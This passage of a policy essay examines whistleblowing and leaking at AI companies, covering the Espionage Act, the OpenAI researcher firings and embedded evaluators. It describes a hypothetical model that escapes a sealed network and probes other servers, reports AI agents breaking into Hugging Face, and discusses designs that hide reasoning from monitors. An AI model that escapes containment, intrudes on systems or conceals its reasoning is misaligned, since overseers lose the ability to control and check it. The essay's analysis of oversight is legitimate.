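Coxon's main claim is a forecast, which nobody can verify in advance. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would make companies cut corners. So he gave journalists and regulators no skipped test or hidden incident to investigate. The companies couldn't put a number on the danger either. When Menin asked them for one at the hearing, OpenAI's representative replied "I don't know", according to Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees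 as City Weighs Guardrails*.

Some sceptics suspect that AI companies talk about danger to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon denied that his warning was a marketing stunt, and giving up his Anthropic equity supports his denial. But he still had shares in OpenAI. According to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), he called them "blood money" at Stanford University in November and added, "I like money, bro". After people ridiculed him, he promised to donate their full value to AI safety organisations.

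If Coxon had produced a document showing a hidden danger, his shares would hardly matter, because readers could judge the document. Shareholdings matter more when a warning depends on one person's judgement, because readers then have to judge that person's honesty too.

Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained instead that Coxon didn't say what anyone should do about the danger. Coxon has since said he wants governments to slow the companies down and Anthropic to refuse to build models that can create their own successors.

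In November an Anthropic slide showed how little the public can check without the company's secrets. The slide showed the growth of Anthropic's "compute multiplier" for pre-training, and apparently came from a presentation to investors when the company was about to sell shares to the public. A multiplier of four means the company can train the same model with a quarter of the computing. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a* (2026) reports that Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, called the slide an important factor in his decision to leave. He presumably meant an earlier version or the figures behind it, because the line on the slide runs to October 2026, after he had left.

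The slide's vertical axis is logarithmic, so growth at a constant percentage rate would appear as a straight line. Coxon said the line curved upwards, which would mean the rate was rising, whatever the numbers were. But the axis has no numbers, and a footnote says the points rest on internal approximations and are only illustrative. Omar Khattab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought this left the chart with no content, while a former Anthropic employee called the footnote routine legal wording.

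Coxon might have settled the argument by disclosing the figures. He said he wished he could talk about them but would not break his confidentiality agreement. Competitors would have learned from the figures how far ahead Anthropic was, though not how it got there. He was right to withhold them, because a legislature that needed them could ask Anthropic for them in confidence.

### Is publishing a secret better than delivering it to one state?

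If an insider leaks a frontier model's training method to a newspaper that prints it, every government and every competitor can learn it, whereas secretly giving it to one foreign ministry reveals it to only one government. Publication can also do the owner more legal harm. If a thief sells a trade secret to one buyer, it is still a trade secret, and the owner can sue to stop the buyer from using it. After a newspaper prints the secret, the owner can no longer stop most readers from using it.

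Papandrea identified two advantages of publication. The public can debate the information, and its owner knows what its enemies know. Both advantages depend on the content. An owner can close a security hole after a newspaper reports it, but can't take back a published training method, and most readers of the method learn nothing about danger. An insider therefore can't justify a disclosure just by saying that she gave it to everyone. Daniel Ellsberg, Chelsea Manning and Mordechai Vanunu all meant to inform the public, but they took very different amounts of care.

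Ellsberg was an analyst at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Defense Department. He had worked on a secret 47-volume history of American decisions about Vietnam, later known as the Pentagon Papers, which showed that several administrations had misled the public about the war. He copied it in 1969, tried to interest members of Congress, and in 1971 gave most of it to *The New York Times*. He held back the four volumes on diplomatic negotiations because he didn't want to disrupt talks that might end the war. The decisions described in the volumes he gave the newspaper were at least three years old.

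The government charged Daniel Ellsberg under the Espionage Act and other laws. In 1973 the judge dismissed the case before a jury reached a verdict, because of government misconduct that included a burglary at the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist.

Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, sent more than 700,000 documents to WikiLeaks in 2010. They included a video of an American helicopter crew killing a group of people in Baghdad, including two Reuters employees. The public had a strong claim to see that video. But Manning also sent about 250,000 diplomatic cables, far more than one person could have read and edited. WikiLeaks and several newspapers at first published a selection with some names removed, but in 2011 WikiLeaks released the whole set unedited.

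Military prosecutors charged Manning with aiding the enemy, on the theory that al-Qaeda could read WikiLeaks. When the judge asked whether they would have brought the same charge over a leak to *The New York Times*, they said yes. In 2013 the judge acquitted Manning of aiding the enemy but convicted her of other offences, including violations of the Espionage Act, and sentenced her to 35 years. President Obama shortened the sentence, and Manning left prison in 2017. The acquittal was welcome, because under the prosecution's theory almost any newspaper story about the armed forces could count as aiding the enemy. But a court-martial verdict does not bind other courts.

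Vanunu had worked as a technician at Dimona, Israel's secret nuclear centre. In 1986 he gave *The Sunday Times* of London a description of the plant and about 60 photographs from inside it. Israel had never admitted having nuclear weapons. The newspaper had nuclear scientists examine the evidence, then reported that Israel might have 100 to 200 warheads. Israeli agents abducted Vanunu in Rome shortly before the story appeared. In 1988 a court convicted him of treason and espionage, and he served 18 years.

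He had spoken to journalists, not a foreign government, so his case was very different from secretly passing information to an enemy. Israelis learned that their country had a large arsenal they had never openly debated. Israel's enemies learned this too, but they couldn't learn how to build an arsenal from its size.

Some of Vanunu's technical details came closer to helping rivals. The scientists who checked his story needed those details, but ordinary readers didn't. An insider at an AI company could give a technical document to a newspaper, which can have an expert check it in confidence and then print only the conclusion.

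### Why the Espionage Act ignores the public interest

The Espionage Act of 1917 punishes anyone who wilfully gives national defence information to a person "not entitled to receive it". Prosecutors don't have to prove that the leaker wanted to hurt the United States or that the leak did any damage. If the leaker passed on knowledge rather than a document, prosecutors must also show that he had reason to believe it could injure the country or help a foreign one. Under the Act, it doesn't matter what the public learned or whether it needed to know. Jurors who thought a leak had ended an illegal programme would still have to convict if the prosecution proved the elements of the offence.

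Courts have refused to limit the Act to spies. In 1984 Samuel Morison, a US Navy intelligence analyst, gave a British defence magazine satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier. He argued that the Act did not apply to leaks to the press, but a federal appeals court rejected the argument in 1988. At Ellsberg's jury trial, his lawyer asked him why he had copied the Pentagon Papers, but the prosecutor objected and the judge did not let Ellsberg answer.

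Defenders of the Act can say that officials with doubts can instead take secrets to an inspector general or to the intelligence committees in Congress. That is a reasonable answer if those bodies act, but Thomas Drake tried both before he went to a newspaper.

### Has the government classified AI developers' secrets?

As far as is publicly known, the United States has not classified the weights, code or research behind any commercial frontier model. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, lets officials classify only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. A model that a company trains at its own expense for its own customers does not normally qualify.

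Developers handle some classified information when they work for the government. Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for American nuclear weapons, to test what information its models can provide about them. It also supplies versions of Claude to agencies that do classified work. OpenAI's models run on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. An employee who learned secrets through such work could be prosecuted under the Espionage Act for giving them to a newspaper.

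Nuclear weapons are an odd exception, because under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 information about their design is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person worked it out. In 1979 the government used this law to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case when another publication printed similar material. Nobody knows how courts would treat a bomb design written by an AI model. An insider who wants to prove that a model can produce one should not give a journalist the transcript.

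The Espionage Act covers information "relating to the national defense", whether or not it is classified, so prosecutors could try to apply it to unclassified results from a military AI project. They would have trouble applying it to an ordinary commercial product. Most AI insiders who go to the press have more to fear from dismissal and a trade secret lawsuit than from the Act. That would change if the government took control of frontier research and classified it, as it did with atomic research in the 1940s.

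### Benkler's defence and the objections to it

Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor who had testified for Manning's defence, wanted Congress to give leakers a way to argue that they had served the public. Benkler (2014), in *A Public Accountability Defense for National Security Leakers and Whistleblowers*, modelled his proposal on the necessity defence, which can excuse a hiker who breaks into a cabin to survive a storm. A leaker would have a defence if she:

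- reasonably believed that she was exposing a substantial violation of law, or substantial systemic error, incompetence or malfeasance, even if it was legal;
- took steps to avoid causing imminent and substantial harm that would outweigh the benefit;
- gave the information to someone likely to bring it to the public.

Ellsberg would have had a strong case under these rules. Manning could have defended releasing the helicopter video but would have struggled to defend sending 250,000 cables that she had not checked for harm. Theodore Hall would have failed the third condition, because Soviet intelligence would not have told the American public about the bomb. The defence therefore separates publication from espionage in a way that the Espionage Act does not.

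Prosecutors would object that a jury can't weigh the harm of a leak without hearing more secrets. A defendant could threaten to reveal them in court unless the government dropped the case, a tactic lawyers call graymail. Since 1980 a federal statute has reduced the problem by letting judges replace classified evidence with summaries. But a summary as brief as "damaged relations with an ally" may be too vague for a jury to weigh the harm.

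Another objection is that a jury would rule long after the leak. If it decided that the leaker had been unreasonable, she could go to prison, but a foreign government that had read the leaked material would still have the information. This is true, but it is also true under current law. A leaker relying on the defence would still risk prison if the jury disagreed with her, so she would have good reason to be careful.

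The phrase "systemic error" causes more trouble. An official who thinks a war is a mistake could say that every document about it exposes a systemic error, and an AI employee who believes that nobody should build large models could say the same about every company file. Benkler's requirement to avoid harm would stop some of these people. A safer test would also require that the document reveal an important fact that the public or its representatives don't know, as Ellsberg's volumes did.

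The defence would not help most AI insiders as long as their legal trouble comes from trade secret law. Congress could add a defence to that law, similar to the one in the European Union's Trade Secrets Directive, for insiders who have already reported to a regulator without success and who give a journalist only the information needed to warn the public.

### Sorting an incident report

The case of the engineer whose company hid a model's nine-hour escape can show what "no more than the warning needs" would mean in practice. Suppose she sent her logs to the regulator, it did nothing for six months, and she decides to go to a newspaper. By now she also has the company's 12-page internal report on the escape.

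| Part of the report | What the public needs | What mainly helps a competitor or an attacker | What she gives the newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline (1 page) | When the model got out, how long it ran and who noticed | Very little | The whole page |
| Alarm (1 page) | Staff had switched the alarm off three weeks earlier because it kept sounding for no reason | A reminder to check their own alarms | The whole page |
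| Route out (3 pages) | The model used a flaw in the sealed network, which the company has not fixed | The exact flaw, software versions and network addresses | One sentence |
| Actions outside (2 pages) | The model tried to get into two other servers and failed | The commands it ran, which an attacker could reuse | One sentence |
| Model and training (3 pages) | Whether the training made an escape more likely | The model's design, code, data and settings | One sentence |
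| Test scores and release plan (1 page) | Whether the company will soon sell the model | Exact scores, price and release date | One sentence |
| Managers' decision (1 page) | Who left the escape out of the report to the regulator, and why | Nothing | The page, without the names of junior staff |

The engineer gives the newspaper three of the 12 pages almost unchanged and replaces the other nine with four sentences. For each detail, she can ask whether the accusation would still stand without it. The accusation that managers hid the escape does not depend on the model's size, so she leaves the size out.

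The pages on training are the hardest to sort. Suppose they show that the company rewarded the model for finishing its tasks and never penalised it for leaving the sealed network. The public needs to know that, because it suggests the same thing could happen again. Competitors would learn mainly about a mistake to avoid. Saunders defines a trade secret as information that would let a competitor replicate the model. Competitors could not do that from this fact alone, but they might get much closer with the reward formula and the code that applies it.

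If the newspaper reports that the flaw in the network is still open, attackers may go looking for it. The journalist can tell the company a week before publication, which gives it time to fix the flaw and leaves everything important in the story.

If the engineer shortens the report, she may also be accused of removing whatever favoured the company. She should tell the journalist what she cut and why, and keep any fact that weakens her case, such as the fact that the model's attempts on the other servers failed. The journalist can then ask the company about particular times and decisions. If the company says the missing pages clear its managers, it can release the relevant lines itself.

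Competitors will still learn from the story that the company has a model that can get out of a sealed network. The engineer can't leave out this one useful detail, because it is what the public needs to know.

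## Is telling an outside safety researcher whistleblowing?

The engineer whose company hid a model's escape could take her report to an outside safety researcher instead of a newspaper. The researcher would understand the logs better than most journalists, and he could keep the pages on training confidential. Telling him is whistleblowing if he may be able to do something about the danger, for example by publishing an analysis that the company has to answer. Telling him is also a leak unless the company has allowed it.

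On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers whom it had suspected of leaking to a safety researcher outside the company. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. The three say they gave away no secrets and that OpenAI's reasons were a pretext.

### From a proposal to three dismissals

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People can read it to check what a model is planning. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni led a paper urging companies to preserve this ability. Their co-authors included Jasmine Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. A Wall Street Journal investigation, carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, describes what happened next to Korbak, Balesni and Wang.

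In the summer of 2026, people at AI companies were discussing new designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing down less of its reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel whose two dozen members included Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

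In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, investigate the attack. METR's team initially had two days on site and ended up with six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property, while Korbak complained internally that METR would see too little. OpenAI put Korbak on the team working with METR, and METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the logs. Korbak messaged him on OpenAI's chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. METR published its findings in late August.

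That summer, Greenblatt was therefore both campaigning about how companies should design their models and investigating an incident with OpenAI's permission. An employee who sent him a log from the attack was helping the investigation, but one who described the next model's design in the same chat might have been leaking.

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused", although he too worried about a race to build models that nobody can monitor. Within weeks OpenAI told staff that it was investigating the leak. In late September its security staff called in Balesni, Korbak and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says that the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected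 leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. Some of the researchers had set those chats to delete automatically.

About a week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October. Greenblatt denies giving confidential material to The Information and says he never shares such material with reporters.

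The three wrote to OpenAI's board and safety committees. In the letter, as quoted by the AI newsletter thezvi, they asked that OpenAI keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, keep its models monitorable, and let its researchers go on talking openly with outside safety groups. They also asked for clear rules about such contacts, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". They posted the letter on X on 8 October and OpenAI replied the next morning, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). In the reply, which ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) prints in full, OpenAI denied that it had ever fired anyone for raising concerns and said that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter".

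### What OpenAI told each of them

Balesni says OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report, he invites OpenAI to put any specific concerns in writing and predicts it won't.

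Korbak heard that he had breached trust by dealing with a third party through "unsanctioned channels". He wrote on X that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He says nobody told him which message was the problem.

Balesni and Korbak both say that OpenAI's leaders also cited their disappearing messages. A spokeswoman said that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. They are weak evidence of a leak, because people who are careful with secrets use them as well as leakers. Still, OpenAI had a fair reason to want conversations about a confidential investigation kept on a system it could check. If its rules clearly banned Signal, Korbak broke them regardless of what he wrote there, and that might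 justify a warning. It doesn't show that he gave away a secret, but he can't use the deleted messages to show that he didn't.

Wang says OpenAI gave her a reason unrelated to Greenblatt, which was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She had once needed the inbox for work, and says she asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake, reported it immediately and, she says, told nobody what was in it. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company didn't have a problem with the access itself, but Wang says she was given no other reason, which makes it hard to see what she did wrong.

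OpenAI's account is broader and vaguer. It told NPR that the three had violated its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes it as alleging a "pattern of misconduct". OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, which is a fair reason not to publish the details. But if the three are telling the truth about having no written account of their alleged misconduct, privacy does not explain why. Perhaps the company's lawyers didn't want to create a document that a court might later see.

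The table separates what both sides seem to accept from what they dispute and what neither has published.

| Subject | Agreed | Disputed | Never made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with outsiders | OpenAI put Korbak on the team working with METR | Whether he or Balesni went beyond what OpenAI allowed | The terms of any permission |
| Signal | Korbak used it, and OpenAI had not approved it | Whether using it was a serious breach | The deleted messages |
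| Executive's email | Wang still had access and opened a sensitive message | Whether this was the real reason for firing her | What OpenAI says she did wrong, if not the access |
| Company secrets | OpenAI was looking for the source of a leak | Whether any of the three disclosed confidential information | What they allegedly disclosed, and the source of The Information's story |
| OpenAI's motive | All three had openly pressed for more safety | Whether OpenAI fired them for that | The findings of the investigation |

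*OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. If so, a rival might have found it useful, but the phrase could cover anything from a secret design to one widely known in the industry. OpenAI still seemed to have given no fuller explanation by 28 November.

Balesni has suggested an explanation that doesn't involve a plot against safety researchers. He said part of him hoped it was "just a badly executed investigation", run by paranoid people who had slept too little after a difficult summer. A company that has just lost a secret and found a recorder in its conference room may well mistake ordinary conversations for leaks. OpenAI found the recorder on 30 September, the day before it fired the three, but it had already checked their phones by then.

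### Should the law protect it?

Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at the legal research group LawAI, thinks telling an outside safety researcher probably shouldn't count as whistleblowing. Nolan quotes him as saying he knows of no law that protects disclosure to a private safety group. Bullock reserved judgement on whether OpenAI was right to fire the three employees, because he did not know what they had shared or with whom.

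He is right about current law. That matters a great deal in California, where employers can generally fire people for any reason the law doesn't forbid. The three would have been much safer taking a suspected violation to the state's Attorney General, who sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena the week the company fired them.

Bullock did not explain in that statement why the law should stay as it is, but there are good reasons. A regulator can order a company to hand over evidence and can face consequences for leaking it. A private group cannot order a company to do this, and anyone can start one. If the law protected disclosures to any organisation that called itself a safety group, a rival company could fund a two-person group with a website, and an engineer could give it training code without losing his job.

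The argument on the other side is that outside researchers may have expertise that officials lack. A prosecutor may have no idea whether to worry about a design that hides a model's reasoning, while Greenblatt has spent years on the subject. The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter called for an independent expert organisation to be among the permitted recipients for much the same reason. A legislature could meet both concerns with a short list of approved evaluators who must protect trade secrets, much as Britain lists its prescribed persons. Such a list would greatly weaken Bullock's objection, which is strong against a right to tell any private group.

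Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, immediately sided with the researchers. He wrote that OpenAI had reportedly fired them for sharing information with a safety group and that it "looks like they're firing whistleblowers". He promised to send the company a demand for transparency. But Casar was relying on a report that the three had shared confidential information outside the company, which they deny. If they are right, none of them blew the whistle to Greenblatt, because Balesni shared a proposal that OpenAI had cleared him to discuss, Korbak helped an investigation that OpenAI had invited, and Wang told outsiders nothing.

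Balesni may have been a whistleblower because of a warning he gave inside OpenAI. By his account, he warned a board member and a senior executive about a dangerous kind of design that they could have stopped. If OpenAI fired him for that warning and used his contact with Greenblatt as an excuse, then Casar's conclusion was right, but it should have rested on the internal warning rather than that contact.

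*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, with Amber Scorah and Alex Turner, 2026) argues that OpenAI has not earned the benefit of the doubt. OpenAI's president signed the White House accord on 29 September, committing the company to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Two days later the company fired a man who had been a contact for one. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, and it kept quiet for weeks about an incident involving a German-language wiki until outside investigators found it. Pachocki said he wanted to prevent a race towards models that nobody can monitor. Two days later OpenAI released Astra, which it described in its own documentation as harder to monitor.

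All three writers are on the side of insiders. Koch and Scorah help AI whistleblowers, and Turner testified in New York alongside Coxon. Their examples are a good reason not to accept OpenAI's word without evidence, but they don't show what was in Korbak's messages. Even if OpenAI has been slow to admit its failures, it could still have caught an employee giving away secrets. As Nolan points out, nobody has shown that the alleged disclosures concerned any of those incidents.

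The argument about deterrence is stronger, because it holds even if all three were guilty. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. Employees who don't know which of Korbak's messages broke which rule can be safe only if they send no messages like his. OpenAI could have reduced this fear by describing the forbidden conduct in general terms, without naming anyone or revealing the secret.

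OpenAI's written policies are better than this dispute might suggest. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* prohibits retaliation, confirms that staff may report to government agencies, and offers an anonymous phone and online hotline, which the company introduced in April 2024.

AIWI, the group that supports AI insiders, once called the company's policy the most comprehensive public commitment from any frontier developer. But a right to report to the Attorney General does little to help an insider decide what to tell METR.

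### Leopold Aschenbrenner's two disclosures

OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired the safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He gave his side that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its model weights and most important research. He showed it to colleagues and later, after a security incident, to members of the board. He said the company gave him a formal warning for this and later told him the memo was the reason it was firing him rather than warning him again. thezvi's *OpenAI #8* recounts that he had also refused to sign the November 2023 staff letter demanding that the board resign.

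The alleged leak was a different document. Aschenbrenner said he had sent three outside researchers some ideas about future safety and security measures for comment. He said that colleagues often did this and that he had first removed anything sensitive. He also said that when he asked what had been confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028.

OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that it appreciated the concerns he had raised, but that they had not led to his departure. It also disagreed with how he described its security. As far as is publicly known, no court or outside investigator has tested either account.

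The memo was whistleblowing, not a leak, because he used it to warn people who could order a remedy that somebody might steal the company's secrets. The document he sent outside is harder to call whistleblowing, even if his account is true, because asking for comments on a draft neither accuses anyone nor reveals a hidden danger. Sending it was a leak only if he needed permission and didn't have it. His best argument is that OpenAI punished a trivial leak because he had blown the whistle about something else. The test is whether OpenAI would have fired a colleague who sent out the same document but had never written to the board.

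The same test applies to Balesni, who also took a concern to the board and shared a document outside. One difference is that Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him which disclosure he was fired for. Thezvi thinks that telling him made the company look worse, and that the experience may explain why it has said so little about the later dismissals. That guess is plausible, because an outsider can judge whether a line about dates deserves dismissal but can't judge an unspecified breach of trust.

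### When the evaluator has a desk inside the company

A company can remove much of this uncertainty by telling staff to share information with an outside evaluator, since an employee who does so isn't leaking. The evaluator also becomes an insider, who must keep what she learns confidential and may end up blowing the whistle herself.

Anthropic announced such an arrangement with METR on 15 October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it will let evaluators see the information and publish their reasoned conclusions. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, six METR employees get company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems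 as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and Anthropic cannot veto their findings about risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing the redacted material.

Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures are off limits. Anthropic says it withholds architectures because they have a high risk of leaking. This is reasonable, since an evaluator can remember a valuable design after she leaves.

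But a model's architecture can itself be the danger, as Greenblatt and Balesni feared. Suppose an Anthropic researcher worries that the next model will hide its reasoning. She can tell METR that it writes down less of its reasoning than the last one did, which METR can test, but she can't explain the design that causes this. METR usually won't need that explanation unless the design exists only on paper, because then there is no model to test. That is also when it would be easiest to change course.

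The first results came in November, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), about how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely state its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing. They still have to trust METR about what that evidence means, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

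OpenAI's arrangements are tighter. Sam Altman said in September that evaluators should have "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI promised them "deep access" to some internal models and systems, including source code and training data where an assessment needs them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff will spend six weeks on site, and OpenAI approves each of them. They can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can give their full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and say publicly which requests for access OpenAI refused.

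Apollo's terms matter most to a potential whistleblower. OpenAI has approved certain employees to speak to Apollo's team. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) explains. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes a rule that Apollo can't publish what it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

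That last rule has a sensible purpose, because employees repeat gossip and get things wrong. The rule about unapproved employees is much harder to defend. If the engineer with the escaped model worked at Anthropic, she could take her logs to METR's desks and explain them, and the company could not stop METR from reporting the incident. If she worked at OpenAI and were not on the approved list, Apollo would have to bring the company into the conversation first. The managers who hid the escape might then learn that she was talking, so she would do better to use the Attorney General's hotline.

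OpenAI replied to NPR that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. The three fired researchers regard the programme as a retreat from Altman's promise. Balesni says evaluators were still bargaining with OpenAI over small improvements in access the week he left, and he asked colleagues why they were having those conversations at all. The three have an obvious grievance, but the published terms support them on this point.

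An invitation from the company also doesn't create a legal right. If Anthropic fired the engineer and claimed that she had told METR about a model's architecture, American whistleblower law would still not protect her for what she told METR.

### What would settle the two disputes

The table scores each disclosure on the five features, using the same plus and minus signs as for the six invented acts. A question mark here means that the public evidence is inconclusive.

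| Disclosure | Content | Recipient | Channel | Purpose | Excess | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's memo | + weak security | + board members | + internal | + get the security fixed | + none alleged | Whistleblowing, no leak |
| Aschenbrenner's draft | ? safety ideas and a line about dates | ? three researchers with no power over OpenAI | ? private, and normal practice by his account | − get comments | ? the line about dates | Possibly a leak, not whistleblowing |
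| Balesni's warning inside OpenAI | + designs that hide reasoning | + board member and executive | + internal | + prevent such designs | + none alleged | Whistleblowing, no leak |
| Balesni's dealings with Greenblatt | ? a proposal without secrets, or something more | ? a researcher who can persuade but not order | ? authorised, he says, but partly on Signal | + keep reasoning readable | ? unknown | Authorised sharing, or a leak |
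| Korbak's messages about the attack | ? unknown | + investigators whom OpenAI had invited | ? OpenAI's chat system and Signal | + help the investigation | ? unknown | Authorised sharing, unless he went beyond the investigation |
| Wang and the email | ? unknown | − nobody, by her account | − none, by her account | − opened by mistake, by her account | ? unknown | Neither, by her account |

The text Balesni sent to Greenblatt and the permission OpenAI gave him are both unknown. If the text stayed within that permission, he didn't leak anything. If it described a secret design, he did, and the next question would be whether Greenblatt could have understood the danger without that description.

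Korbak's case is harder to settle, because the messages may no longer exist on anyone's phone. It would help to see the instructions OpenAI gave him when it put him on the team, and to know whether any of his colleagues used Signal to talk to evaluators and kept their jobs. If several did, the ban on Signal looks like an excuse.

Wang's should be the easiest. OpenAI's email system probably recorded how often she opened the executive's inbox, whether she forwarded anything, and how quickly she reported the mistake. OpenAI would also have to specify what it accuses her of, since it has said the access was not the problem.

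Identifying The Information's source as someone else would help all three, although investigators who start with the wrong suspicion can still find a real violation. In Aschenbrenner's case, the decisive documents are the version of his draft he sent outside the company and any notes from the meeting where OpenAI fired him. If those notes mention the memo to the board, OpenAI's statement that his security concerns had nothing to do with his departure would be very hard to believe.

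## Is reporting to a foreign authority or a treaty inspector whistleblowing?

An insider who tells a foreign regulator about a danger it has the power to address is blowing the whistle. But American law gives her almost no protection, and the economic espionage statute has no exception for foreign regulators. A treaty on AI could protect her by naming inspectors whom both governments accept. No government has signed such a treaty, but researchers have drafted parts of one.

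### An engineer in California writes to Brussels

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco learns that her company abandoned a model's safety evaluation halfway but told the EU's AI Office it had finished. The company offers the model in Europe, so it has to obey the AI Act, and misleading the Office breaks the Act. She reports the false statement through the Office's whistleblower tool.

California law probably won't protect her. SB 53 covers reports to the state's Attorney General and to federal authorities, and the AI Office is neither. Section 1102.5 doesn't specify whose agencies may receive a report, but it covers only breaches of local, state or federal rules. If the company told the same lie in its public safety framework, it may also have broken SB 53, which is a state law, but she would still have to persuade a court that "government agency" in Section 1102.5 includes foreign ones.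 The AI Whistleblower Protection Act might not help either, because the recipients it lists seem to be American officials.

She would do well to report any breach of American law to an American agency too. AIWI points out that she may qualify for SEC whistleblower protection if her information shows that the company materially misled its shareholders. That protection requires a separate procedure, but she doesn't automatically forfeit it by reporting to the AI Office.

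The trade-secret immunity doesn't cover disclosures to EU officials. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (2017) explains that Congress limited it to disclosures to trusted intermediaries, meaning lawyers and American officials, whom state and federal law require to protect trade secrets. EU officials also have a duty of secrecy, but under European law, which American courts don't enforce. The engineer can probably still show the evidence to her own lawyer, since the immunity refers to a suspected violation "of law" without limiting it to American law. But it probably doesn't protect the lawyer's forwarding of a trade secret to EU officials.

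If her report contains a trade secret, a more alarming possibility is a charge of economic espionage, because she knows a foreign public body will use it. The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* exempts lawful activity by American government bodies but not by foreign ones. A prosecutor could argue that the European Commission is an instrumentality of its member states and that evidence for a fine benefits it. The engineer could reply that she wanted the Office to enforce a safety law, not to acquire American technology. A prosecution seems very unlikely, but she would be relying on the prosecutor's judgment.

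She can avoid most of this risk by telling the Office what to ask for. For example, she could tell it that the evaluation stopped on 4 May and that the safety team has the unfinished report. That probably reveals no trade secret, and the Office can then demand the report from the company.

### Could export controls apply?

The Export Administration Regulations, which the US Commerce Department enforces, restrict sending certain goods, software and technical information abroad. Uploading a controlled file to a server in Brussels counts as an export. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, five years more than the maximum for economic espionage.

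Whether the engineer needs a licence depends on what she sends. A plain statement that the company abandoned a test should not need one, and most ordinary commercial information can go to Belgium without one. She would need to be much more careful with designs for advanced AI chips, because the regulations specifically control some chip technology. Technical data from a military project comes under separate, stricter rules, which generally require State Department approval before any foreigner receives it.

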